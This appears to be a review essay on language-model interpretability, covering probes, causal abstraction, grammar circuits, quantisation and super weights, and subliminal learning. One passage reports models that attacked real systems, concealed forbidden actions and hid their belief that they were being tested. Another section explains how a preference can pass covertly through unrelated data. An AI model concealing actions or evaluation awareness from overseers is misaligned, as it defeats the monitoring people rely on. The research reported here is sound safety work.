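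Defenders of the *bottom-up* approach reply that a readout without a mechanism can mislead. For example, a network can make illegal moves even when the readout of the board is correct. Cammarata thinks that most neurons have one main function, and prefers studying a network's own neurons and circuits to trying to extract features from a hypothesised list, which usually involves ignoring the original network. Shone and Dunlap add that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to follow a computation up through the network.

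Both sides accept that Karvonen's edits work, but they disagree about how far a description that works on tested inputs will hold on untested ones. The chess results favour the top-down approach for steering a model in ordinary games and the bottom-up approach for knowing when that steering will fail. However, the bottom-up approach has not yet provided that knowledge. The Othello researchers planned to rebuild the model by hand from its rules, which would have been a strong test, but had not done so when they wrote.

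### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A stricter standard, *causal abstraction*, seems to give both sides a way to settle such disputes. Under this standard, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

In the indirect-object task, a model should complete the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". A simple algorithm for this records only whether the first or second name appears again, then outputs the other name. To test whether a model works this way, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on a sentence in which the first name repeats, then copy the part of its activity that supposedly records this fact into its run on the original sentence. The swap succeeds if the model now answers "John", as the algorithm would. The share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer is the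 *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The part to swap can be a set of neurons, but researchers usually search for an *alignment map* φ, which turns the activity h into new coordinates φ(h). They swap some of those coordinates, then use the inverse map φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activity. Most studies require φ to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, some map will fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task. Meeting the standard would then be no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The main assumptions are that each layer's activity differs for every input, so no information about the input is lost, and that some activity at each layer can produce each possible output. A sufficiently complex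 map can then identify the input from the activity, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose activity that makes the network give the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name task. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after full training, and the map needed for a perfect fit became simpler as training went on. A good fit is therefore informative when the map is simple, since a complex map may be powerful enough to fit even a model that cannot do the task.

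The chess results hold up fairly well against the objection that a probe might compute the board itself. Karvonen's probes and edits are linear, and his probes did far worse on random networks than on trained ones. The original Othello result was more open to this objection because a nonlinear probe could have computed part of the board. Later linear probes removed much of that doubt. The trained transformations that researchers use to look for modules also need controls like the comparison with random networks.

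But the objection also weakens the claim that one can study content without a theory of mechanism. Restricting φ to linear maps assumes that networks store information along directions, which is a claim about how they work. A linear map will miss information stored in another form, and a more flexible map may seem to find information that the network doesn't store. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

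### From mechanisms to translations

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards a top-down approach. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, which it pursued by breaking the network into components and describing how they interact. A complete account proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months and on describing models at several levels of abstraction.

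Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Auditors have relied on reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. These are questions about content, and investigators need answers before a complete account of the circuits is available.

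A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. Neither decision shows that networks lack separable mechanisms, since a team might stop looking for mechanisms that exist but are too numerous to catalogue in time.

One tool that made the new approach attractive translates a model's activity into ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders, taught researchers a great deal but produced output that was hard to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other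 learns to turn the description back into the activation. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The translator is an entire language model, so it is far more complex than a linear probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. If the model's activity mainly records that a prompt contains a suspiciously neat scenario, the translator might infer that the scenario is a test and write that the model suspects one, even if the model does not. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

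A chess network would be useful for measuring how often such translations are wrong, because anyone can check a description of the board against the actual board. The test would have to include positions chosen by an adversary, since an auditor is most likely to need the translation when a model is behaving unusually.

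## Is grammar handled apart from arithmetic, reasoning and knowledge?

A sentence has a grammatical structure that the text does not spell out but that researchers can check a network against. "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food", yet the chef is the one with no food. Linguists show this with a tree that links "chef" directly to "was", and "store" to "was" only through other words. A language model has to get these links right to predict what the chef does next, so it may contain something like a parser. A probe alone cannot show whether any such parser is separate from the model's arithmetic, reasoning and factual knowledge.

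### Trees in the distances between words

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in ELMo and BERT, two leading language networks of the time. Their method relies on counting links. One link separates "chef" from "was" in the example, and four separate "store" from "was". The *structural probe* is a table of learned weights, B, that maps each word's vector into a new space where

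‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j).

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the network's vectors for two words, and d(i, j) is the number of links between them. If this holds, joining the words that are closest together in the new space reproduces the tree.

The square has a geometric interpretation. If each link is a step of length one, at right angles to all the other steps, then by Pythagoras' theorem four steps lead to a point √4 = 2 units away, so the squared distance equals the number of links.

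Hewitt and Manning found maps that recover syntax trees from ELMo and BERT but not from simpler baselines, so the probe cannot build the trees without something the trained networks supply. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay about the method, examines sentences in which several plural nouns stand between a singular subject and its verb. The recovered trees contain mistakes, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stay close together. This holds even when the verb is wrongly plural, so BERT is probably not just matching singular words with singular words.

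Researchers have since extended the method to newer models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later version, the polar probe, which also recovers the direction and type of each link. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) tested 13 models from four families on questions that move a word such as "what" to the front. They used the probe to measure the distance between the subject and verb of the inner clause, such as "Tom" and "bought" in "What did Ann say Tom bought?" In the trees used to train the probe, these two words are always the same number of links apart. But the measured distance was shorter than a baseline when the inner verb was finite, like "bought", and longer when it was an infinitive, as in "What did Ann want Tom to buy?"

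This pattern appeared in all 13 models, so they seem to encode a grammatical distinction that the probe's training trees do not contain. That makes it harder to argue that the probe merely imposed its own structure. The causal evidence is weaker, because when Chen and Chin swapped the activity of the main verb ("say" or "want" in these examples), the two distances moved in opposite directions in only 8 of the 13.

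The encoding is also less abstract than a textbook syntax tree. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured how well structural probes recover each type of grammatical link. The typical distance between the linked words and the variety of governing words explained most of the variation. An ideal parser would connect "keys" with "are" equally well across two words or twenty. But long distances also make parsing harder for people, so this result does not show that the models lack a parser.

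### When grammar appears in training

Finding a structure with a probe does not show whether the model needs it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) by interfering with the training of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads each specialise in one type of grammatical link. To fill the gap in "builds ugly ___", for example, one head might attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

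This attention to grammatical partners appeared abruptly in every training run, during a steep fall in the loss between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model's score also rose sharply on BLiMP, a test covering 67 points of English grammar. Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

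To find out whether the attention caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j).

L₀ is the ordinary loss, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight that any head places between two grammatically linked words. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. When the penalty applied throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability did not occur.

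A study of finished models would probably have missed this, because the strength of the attention did not correlate with the model's abilities across training runs with different random starting values. Here the later ability depended on the earlier mechanism, whereas in the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, function-vector heads developed even though the researchers had suppressed copying.

But the experiment is weak evidence for a separate grammar module, because grammatical partners also carry much of a sentence's meaning. For example, "builds" and "ugly" help predict "nests" for reasons beyond grammar. A model that cannot attend to grammatical partners should get worse at many things, and the penalised model did have a higher overall loss.

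Grammatical attention also competed with another way of predicting words that caused a separate drop in the loss at about 6,000 steps. When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the model later outperformed an ordinary one, although the advantage faded with longer training. Applying it past 6,000 steps did lasting damage. Grammar therefore did not develop independently of the network's other abilities, though the finished network may still handle it somewhat separately.

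### Is there one circuit for grammar?

If grammar is a module, different grammatical tasks should share many components, and other tasks should use few of them. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested both predictions. The idea of a separate grammar module comes from brain research, which suggests that language regions are largely distinct from those for mathematics and for reasoning about other people. Mahowald and colleagues accordingly distinguish *formal* linguistic ability (getting the form of language right) from *functional* ability (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation).

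Hanna and colleagues chose five formal tasks and five functional ones. The formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, the choice between "ever" and "never", category names ("roses are a type of flower") and the plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included the indirect-object task, tracking the contents of boxes and naming capital cities. The five models had 2 to 8 billion parameters.

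They defined a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. To test a circuit, they ran the model on one sentence, such as "The keys on the cabinet", but gave every connection outside the circuit the activity it has on "The key on the cabinet". They then calculated the circuit's *faithfulness*,

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the intact model's score, m_∅ is its score on the altered sentence, and m_C is its score with only the circuit intact. For example, if the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one is 0.6 for the intact model, −0.6 for the altered sentence and 0.42 for the circuit, F is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. This was the minimum they required. The resulting circuits were small, averaging 0.7% of the model's connections for subject–verb agreement and 3% for naming an object's colour.

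Formal and functional circuits had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.11, which fits the hypothesis. But pairs of formal circuits had a median overlap of only 0.15, so there was no common grammar circuit. Circuits for similar tasks overlapped more, whatever their category, with an average of 0.27 among the indirect-object, colour and box tasks, for example. The functional tasks were all in English and might therefore have used the grammar circuits too, so Hanna and colleagues added sums in symbols and a task that repeated random tokens. The circuits for these overlapped with the formal circuits by about 0.09, nearly as much as those for the English functional tasks did.

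The researchers also ran each circuit on the other tasks, which accounts for how much each shared connection matters. A formal circuit typically recovered 0.11 of the model's performance on another formal task. Between formal and functional tasks, the figure was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The formal tasks therefore form a group by this measure, and the grouping was clearer when they repeated the analysis with smaller and larger units. The group is loose, though, because a circuit that recovers only a ninth of the performance on another grammar task can hardly perform most of the computation that task needs.

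### Agreement hangs together

A finer comparison, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda et al., 2025), suggests that some parts of grammar share units and others do not. It covers all 67 points of grammar in BLiMP and seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each point of grammar, it selects the 1% of units whose strength of activity differs most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These units are single coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons inside MLP blocks.

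The selection was stable. When they divided the sentences for one point of grammar into halves, the units they selected using each half overlapped by 63% to 95%. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop from zeroing the selected units ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma.

No unit in any model appeared on the lists for all 67 points, which is evidence against a general grammar unit. The lists mostly differed from one another, with agreement as the main exception. The lists for subject–verb agreement, determiner–noun agreement ("these keys") and pronoun agreement ("she helped herself") shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with the lists for other kinds of grammar.

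In one control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with other words, changing the meaning but leaving the grammar correct. The units that responded to these changes had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. This is somewhat less than the overlap between kinds of agreement, so they conclude that the agreement units mainly capture grammar. But it is also well above the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, so some of the agreement units probably respond to words as well as to rules.

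Language models use some of the same units for agreement in different languages. In Gemma, the agreement units for English and Russian overlapped by 10%, and those for English and Chinese by 2%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the units for subject–verb agreement in pairs of languages, drawn from 90, and found overlaps ranging from zero to 72%, with the highest between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical data, those with more similar grammar shared more units. Grammar may not be the only reason, because closely related languages also have similar words and endings.

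### Parsing a sentence and parsing a sum

Arithmetic is a harder test of separation because it has its own grammar. In 6 + 2 × 5, the 2 belongs with the 5, much as "many" belongs with "students" in "many students study". A general-purpose parser could handle both arithmetic and language. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, 2026) compared the two kinds of parsing in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

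In the arithmetic version, the model had to say which part of an expression to calculate first, without calculating it. In the sentence version, it had to name the main word of the innermost phrase, which is "students" in "many students study" but "study" in "students often study". Kisako and colleagues found a circuit for each of these two tasks and eight others, by much the same method as Hanna and colleagues, and ran each circuit on every task. The table gives some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, with each circuit limited to the top 2.5% of connections. A score above 1 means the circuit did better than the whole model.

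| Circuit | Calculation | Expression parsing | Sentence parsing | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Expression parsing | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Sentence parsing | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

In all five models, neither of the two parsing circuits recovered more than 0.26 of the performance on the other's task. Kisako and colleagues tentatively conclude that there is no clear evidence of a shared circuit for language and arithmetic. The circuits also remained broadly separate when they used the top 5% of connections, or only as many as each task needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.85.

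But the table gives equally little support for a shared grammar circuit. The sentence-parsing and subject–verb agreement circuits were useless for each other's tasks. In all five models, the sentence-parsing circuit transferred better to spelling out an arithmetic expression in words than to agreement. Sentence parsing and spelling out arithmetic both require the model to follow an instruction about some text and select the right piece of it. Many people speak grammatically but could not name the main word of the innermost phrase. A model could likewise use one mechanism to parse and another to answer questions about parsing, so the task may have failed to identify the mechanism that parses.

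The separation between language and arithmetic was also lopsided. The calculation circuit recovered nothing on agreement, but the agreement circuit recovered 0.24 on calculation, 40% of the calculation circuit's own score. It also did better than the sentence-parsing circuit on expression parsing. Some of the agreement circuit's success on arithmetic comes from scoring only the first token of each answer, such as the "2" in "2 * 5". When Kisako and colleagues scored whole answers, it did worse on expression parsing. The rest may come from general-purpose components that most circuits include. Kisako and colleagues caution that a few shared connections could matter a lot, so a small overlap doesn't necessarily mean the circuits are independent.

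Calculation did not seem to depend much on the expression-parsing circuit either, which recovered only 0.24 of it. This may be because models do arithmetic with a collection of rough rules instead of parsing the expression and working through it step by step. If so, language and arithmetic may be separate partly because models never treat an expression as having a grammar.

### Four domains in larger models

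The strongest evidence for modularity by ability comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each problem had an original version and an altered one with a different answer. They estimated each MLP neuron's effect on the answer with a simpler relative of EAP-IG, the method Li and Subramani used.

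They added up these estimates over all the problems in each task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 per model. The sets of neurons for two tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm that wasn't given the domain labels largely recovered the four groups.

They then tested whether the neurons for one task mattered for another. For example, after "The actresses", the model should continue with "stand". The researchers took the neurons they had found for a different task, such as determiner–noun agreement, and set their activity to what it would have been after "The actress". If the model then gives "stands" a higher probability than "stand", those neurons also carry information used to choose the verb form. These swaps lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks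 came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

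Language was the most separate domain. Swapping its neurons hardly affected the other domains, and swapping theirs lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points, which is a good double dissociation. The 25.9-point average makes the other domains look more separate than they are, because 380 of the 580 within-domain pairings come from formal reasoning, which has the largest effect. Counting each domain equally would give about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the effects on its own tasks and on other tasks was not statistically significant.

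The four domains resemble a nearly decomposable system, in Simon's sense, more than four self-contained modules. Two tasks in the same domain typically have a Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, so if each has 2,000 important neurons, they share about 457 of them, or 23%. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, which is still around 60 times what chance would produce.

Even the overlap among the language tasks may overstate what grammatical tasks have in common. Three of the eight language tasks test determiner–noun agreement in slightly different sentences. If the three pairs formed by these tasks had an overlap of 50%, for instance, the other 25 pairs would average only about 5%.

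### Why the studies disagree

Hanna and colleagues found no clear grammar circuit, while Han and colleagues found a distinct language domain. Both studies found similar overlap among language tasks, with a median of 0.15 in the first and a mean of 0.099 in the second. They differ in the overlap between language and other tasks, which was 0.11 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

The unit of analysis probably explains much of this. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every MLP block, and that most of the connections common to all the circuits ran between these blocks. Two tasks that use different neurons in the same block will then appear to share a component, as in Li and Subramani's comparison of blocks with neurons. Hanna and colleagues also repeated their analysis on what they call neurons, but these were the coordinates of a component's output. Many hidden neurons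 contribute to each coordinate, so this test differed from the one Han and colleagues ran.

The threshold for counting a neuron as "important" matters just as much. When Han and colleagues raised it from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the ratio between the two fell from more than four to 1.4. Chance alone would produce an overlap of only about 3% at that size. In the one model where they tested the effect on accuracy, swapping the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by nearly 17 in the others. The domains are therefore distinct in their most influential neurons but share many of the rest. An explanation with a coarse precision scale could treat language and reasoning as separate, but one that had to account for most of the model's performance could not. For the same reason, the circuits of Hanna and colleagues,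 which had to recover 85% of performance, should look more mixed.

Averaging over examples also hides differences in which neurons each example uses. A neuron with an effect of 1 on a tenth of the problems scores higher than one with an effect of 0.05 on all of them. The top neurons for a task may therefore be a pool from which each sentence uses only a few. This would explain why Kryvosheieva and colleagues found stable lists when they averaged over 500 sentence pairs, while Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur from one example to the next. A list of neurons for "agreement" can be reproducible even if it is not the mechanism that handles any particular sentence.

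The ablation method changes the size of the effects more than their pattern. Giving neurons their activity from the altered problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas setting them to their average only removes information. In the model where Han and colleagues compared the methods, using averages instead reduced the loss on language tasks from 19.6 points to 6.2 and the loss on physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains stayed below 1 point. The separation holds with either method, but these neurons carry less of each ability than the larger losses suggest.

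Another possibility is that the domains differ mainly in what their texts are about. Social problems mention people and feelings, and physical ones mention objects and materials. Armstrong and colleagues found neurons that specialise in a language but none that specialise in an academic subject, which suggests that subject matter alone would not produce such clear groups. Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best of these groupings matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the grouping based on neurons. But the link between sharing a domain and sharing neurons was much weaker when they controlled for the best measure of prompt similarity than when they controlled for cruder measures of wording, so similar meaning probably explains part of the pattern.

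Han and colleagues also ran this analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The analysis separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The researchers argue that modules for reasoning appear only in models that can reason. They may be right, but this result was almost unavoidable, because the method looks for neurons that change the answer, and GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Comparing the six large models also reveals little about the effect of size, since their ratios of within-domain to cross-domain overlap range from 3.5 to 5.9 with no clear trend.

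### Does grammar come first?

Two abilities can use separate neurons without belonging to separate levels. If grammar were a lower level than reasoning, the model would compute a sentence's structure first, and reasoning would depend only on the result. Changing the wording would then not affect the reasoning, as long as the structure and meaning stayed the same.

Han and colleagues found some signs of such an order. The important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but only language also had a substantial number in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the early layers parse the input into a representation that the reasoning systems can use.

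Their method may have exaggerated this difference because it scored neurons only at the last token before the answer. Judging by their examples, in about half of the language tasks that token is the word that differs between the two versions, such as "these" or "this" in "Some customers know these", so neurons in the earliest layers can respond to the difference. An arithmetic problem ends with the same equals sign in both versions, so activations at that position can differ only after attention heads have brought in information about the numbers. Some of the early "language" neurons may therefore reflect the position of the changed word. Scoring only the last token also misses most of the parsing, which presumably happens at earlier words.

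Better evidence for separate levels comes from arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues gave their models the same kind of sum in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"). In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for digits recovered 0.53 of the performance on sums in words, nearly as much as the 0.57 that the circuit for words recovered. The notation is a fine detail here, and the calculation is largely independent of it. When the model had to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it, the most important connections changed considerably.

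However, grammar cannot always be worked out before knowledge is available. In "Ann ate the pasta with a fork", the last three words describe how Ann ate, while in "Ann ate the pasta with a sauce" they describe the pasta. Both sentences have the same parts of speech in the same order, so a parser without information about forks and sauces could not determine which structure is right. None of these studies tested such sentences. They used problems in which the grammar was clear and only one thing changed at a time, which is also where separate parts should be easiest to find. A model that resolves such sentences has to combine grammar with knowledge somewhere, and the middle layers that the domains share would be a natural place.

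## Can small details of the weights or the text change large-scale behaviour?

If a network has separate scales, disturbing its fine details should barely change its coarse behaviour. Developers in effect test this whenever they compress a model to fit on cheaper hardware.

### Rounding billions of weights at once

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values. *Quantisation* rounds the weights to fewer bits, such as 4, which allow only 16 values. A simple version takes a group of neighbouring weights, places 16 evenly spaced values from the smallest weight to the largest, and rounds each weight to the nearest value, which changes almost all of them.

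Studies of quantisation usually report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. *AAAC* (2026) proposes a refined way to choose the 16 values. In its results for Llama-3.1-8B on a collection of web text, plain rounding raised perplexity from 9.50 to 10.21, and the refined method raised it to 9.84. These changes correspond to increases in loss of about 0.07 and 0.04 nats.

The ε criterion applies here. Let X be the average loss on this text, c the rounded weights, and d the remainders that rounding discards, with ε set to 0.1 nats. The original and rounded models have the same c and differ only in d. X changes by 0.07 nats, which is less than ε, so the model passes. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B fails with plain rounding, which raises its loss by 0.12 nats, but passes with the refined method, which raises it by 0.06 nats.

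However, the criterion has to hold for every permitted d, and this experiment compares only two, the actual remainders and no remainders. It gives good evidence that fine detail is irrelevant on average but little evidence about the worst case.

Armstrong and colleagues rounded only the weights that MLP blocks use to write their output to the residual stream. This raised the loss by 0.028 to 0.081 nats in their three models, and no language was systematically affected more than the others. Slightly changing a very large number of weights did much less harm than removing the neurons for a language or for code, which had raised the loss by 1.8 to 3.4 nats.

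### Why the errors mostly cancel

A neuron adds up thousands of inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If rounding shifts each product up or down at random, the shifts mostly cancel. With 4,096 inputs, the total error is typically 64 times smaller than if every shift went the same way.

Errors from different layers can cancel in a similar way. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) analyses linear networks, which have no activation functions. In these networks, if a layer's rounding errors average to zero whatever happened in earlier layers, they do not systematically reinforce the errors inherited from those layers. Real transformers are nonlinear, so this result is only a guide to their behaviour.

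Training also protects large-scale behaviour from small changes in the weights. At the end of successful training, the loss is near a minimum, where it is almost flat, so a small change in the weights raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the change. The *linearity theorem*, from *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024), extends this to whole models. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that the rise in perplexity is approximately the sum of a contribution from each layer. Each contribution is the layer's squared rounding error, relative to the size of its weights, multiplied by a constant for that layer.

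The squared error also suggests at what precision rounding should start to harm a network. Evenly spaced values are 2.1 times as far apart at 3 bits as at 4 bits, and five times as far apart at 2 bits, so the squared errors are about 4.6 and 25 times as large. In *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026), MobileLLM-1B's average accuracy on eight reasoning tests was 61.2% at 4 bits, 55.5% at 3 bits and 41.6% at 2 bits, compared with about 35% for guessing.

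Even 4 bits per weight can be too few. *OJBKQ* (2026) found that plain rounding to 4 bits frequently made perplexity diverge in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and that better methods still caused noticeable damage in some of them. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model kept roughly 94% to 97% of its accuracy on reasoning tests, and the 4-bit weights were the main source of the loss.

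Particular abilities can also get much worse while the average loss barely changes. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) started with a version of Llama-3.2-3B whose activations had already been rounded to 4 bits, which had lowered its score on a test of factual recall by 5.9 percentage points. Rounding the weights as well increased the drop to 13.3 points, while perplexity rose by less than 0.4. The discarded detail would therefore count as irrelevant if the chosen observable were perplexity, but not if it were factual recall.

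### One weight out of seven billion

Cancellation needs many small errors, so it does not protect against a large change to one important weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a *super weight* in an early MLP block of Llama-7B, a single weight whose removal stops the model from producing meaningful text.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tests |
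|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Set the 7,000 largest other weights to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Set the super weight to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Set the super weight to zero, but restore the activation it produces | 721 | 50.1% |

Removing the super weight raises the loss by 5.4 nats, compared with 0.07 for the 7,000 other weights, some of which are larger.

The super weight matters because it amplifies an activation that is already large. This produces an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream, which stays at the same size and position through the later layers, whatever the prompt. The super weight also lowers the probabilities of common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous value without the weight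 recovers only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

Attention heads can sometimes make up for the loss of another head, but nothing in the network makes up for the loss of this weight. The size of a change to the weights is also a poor guide to the harm it does. In OLMo-1B, for example, setting two super weights to zero together has the same kind of effect. No weight in the model is larger than 0.83, so the total squared change is at most 1.4. If rounding shifted each of the model's 1.28 billion weights by a typical 0.002, the total squared change would be about 5,000.

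Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test on five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), using the positions Yu and colleagues published. All five collapsed, with OLMo-1B's perplexity rising from 13 to nearly 48,000. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose almost as much, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so even a change this drastic can look moderate by another measure.

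Subramanian and colleagues also tested five other models, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. This part of their evidence is weak because they removed the weights with the largest values, whereas Yu and colleagues chose weights by looking for sudden spikes in a model's activity. The five models may have super weights that Subramanian and colleagues missed.

If the permitted changes include setting any single weight to zero, super weights refute the claim that fine detail never matters. They do not refute the claim that it matters little on average, because removing thousands of other large weights does little harm. Quantisation can still work because rounding normally leaves a super weight close to its original value. A claim about separation of scales can therefore be true for small changes to all the weights but false for a large change to one.

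A super weight is not a module either. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the weights they had selected as super weights and froze the rest, both OLMo models fell to chance on the science test. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B, its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once. Their explanation is that a super weight works only in coordination with the weights around it.

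### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Fine detail in the training data can also have large effects. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a preference to another through data that seem unrelated to it. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
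3. Train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal. It now says "cat" much more often.

A person can't tell these lists from those of a teacher with no preference. Cloud's team found that the transfer failed between models with different starting weights, and they offered a mathematical explanation, which is simplified below.

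Suppose both models start with weights θ and a small amount of training moves the teacher to θ + δ. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jδ, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. The student is still at θ, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by Jδ. If it takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

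Δ = ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on *any* input moves the student either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If δ strengthened a preference for cats, the student's step will tend to strengthen it too, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different table of sensitivities, so the overlap need not be positive.

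Each list of numbers pushes the student only slightly towards loving cats, but the pushes add up rather than cancelling as rounding errors do, because they have a common source.

The proof covers only one small step of training, which normally takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the argument still holds over many steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. The student learned to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

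The steps that imitated the teacher were almost at right angles to the steps that would have improved digit recognition, with an average alignment of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each step, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, although it still matched the three meaningless outputs just as well. This is strong causal evidence for the argument, at least in a small network.

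### How much depends on a shared starting point?

Language models do not need identical starting weights for subliminal learning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the data themselves, the model's size and the architecture. They found some transfer in every condition.

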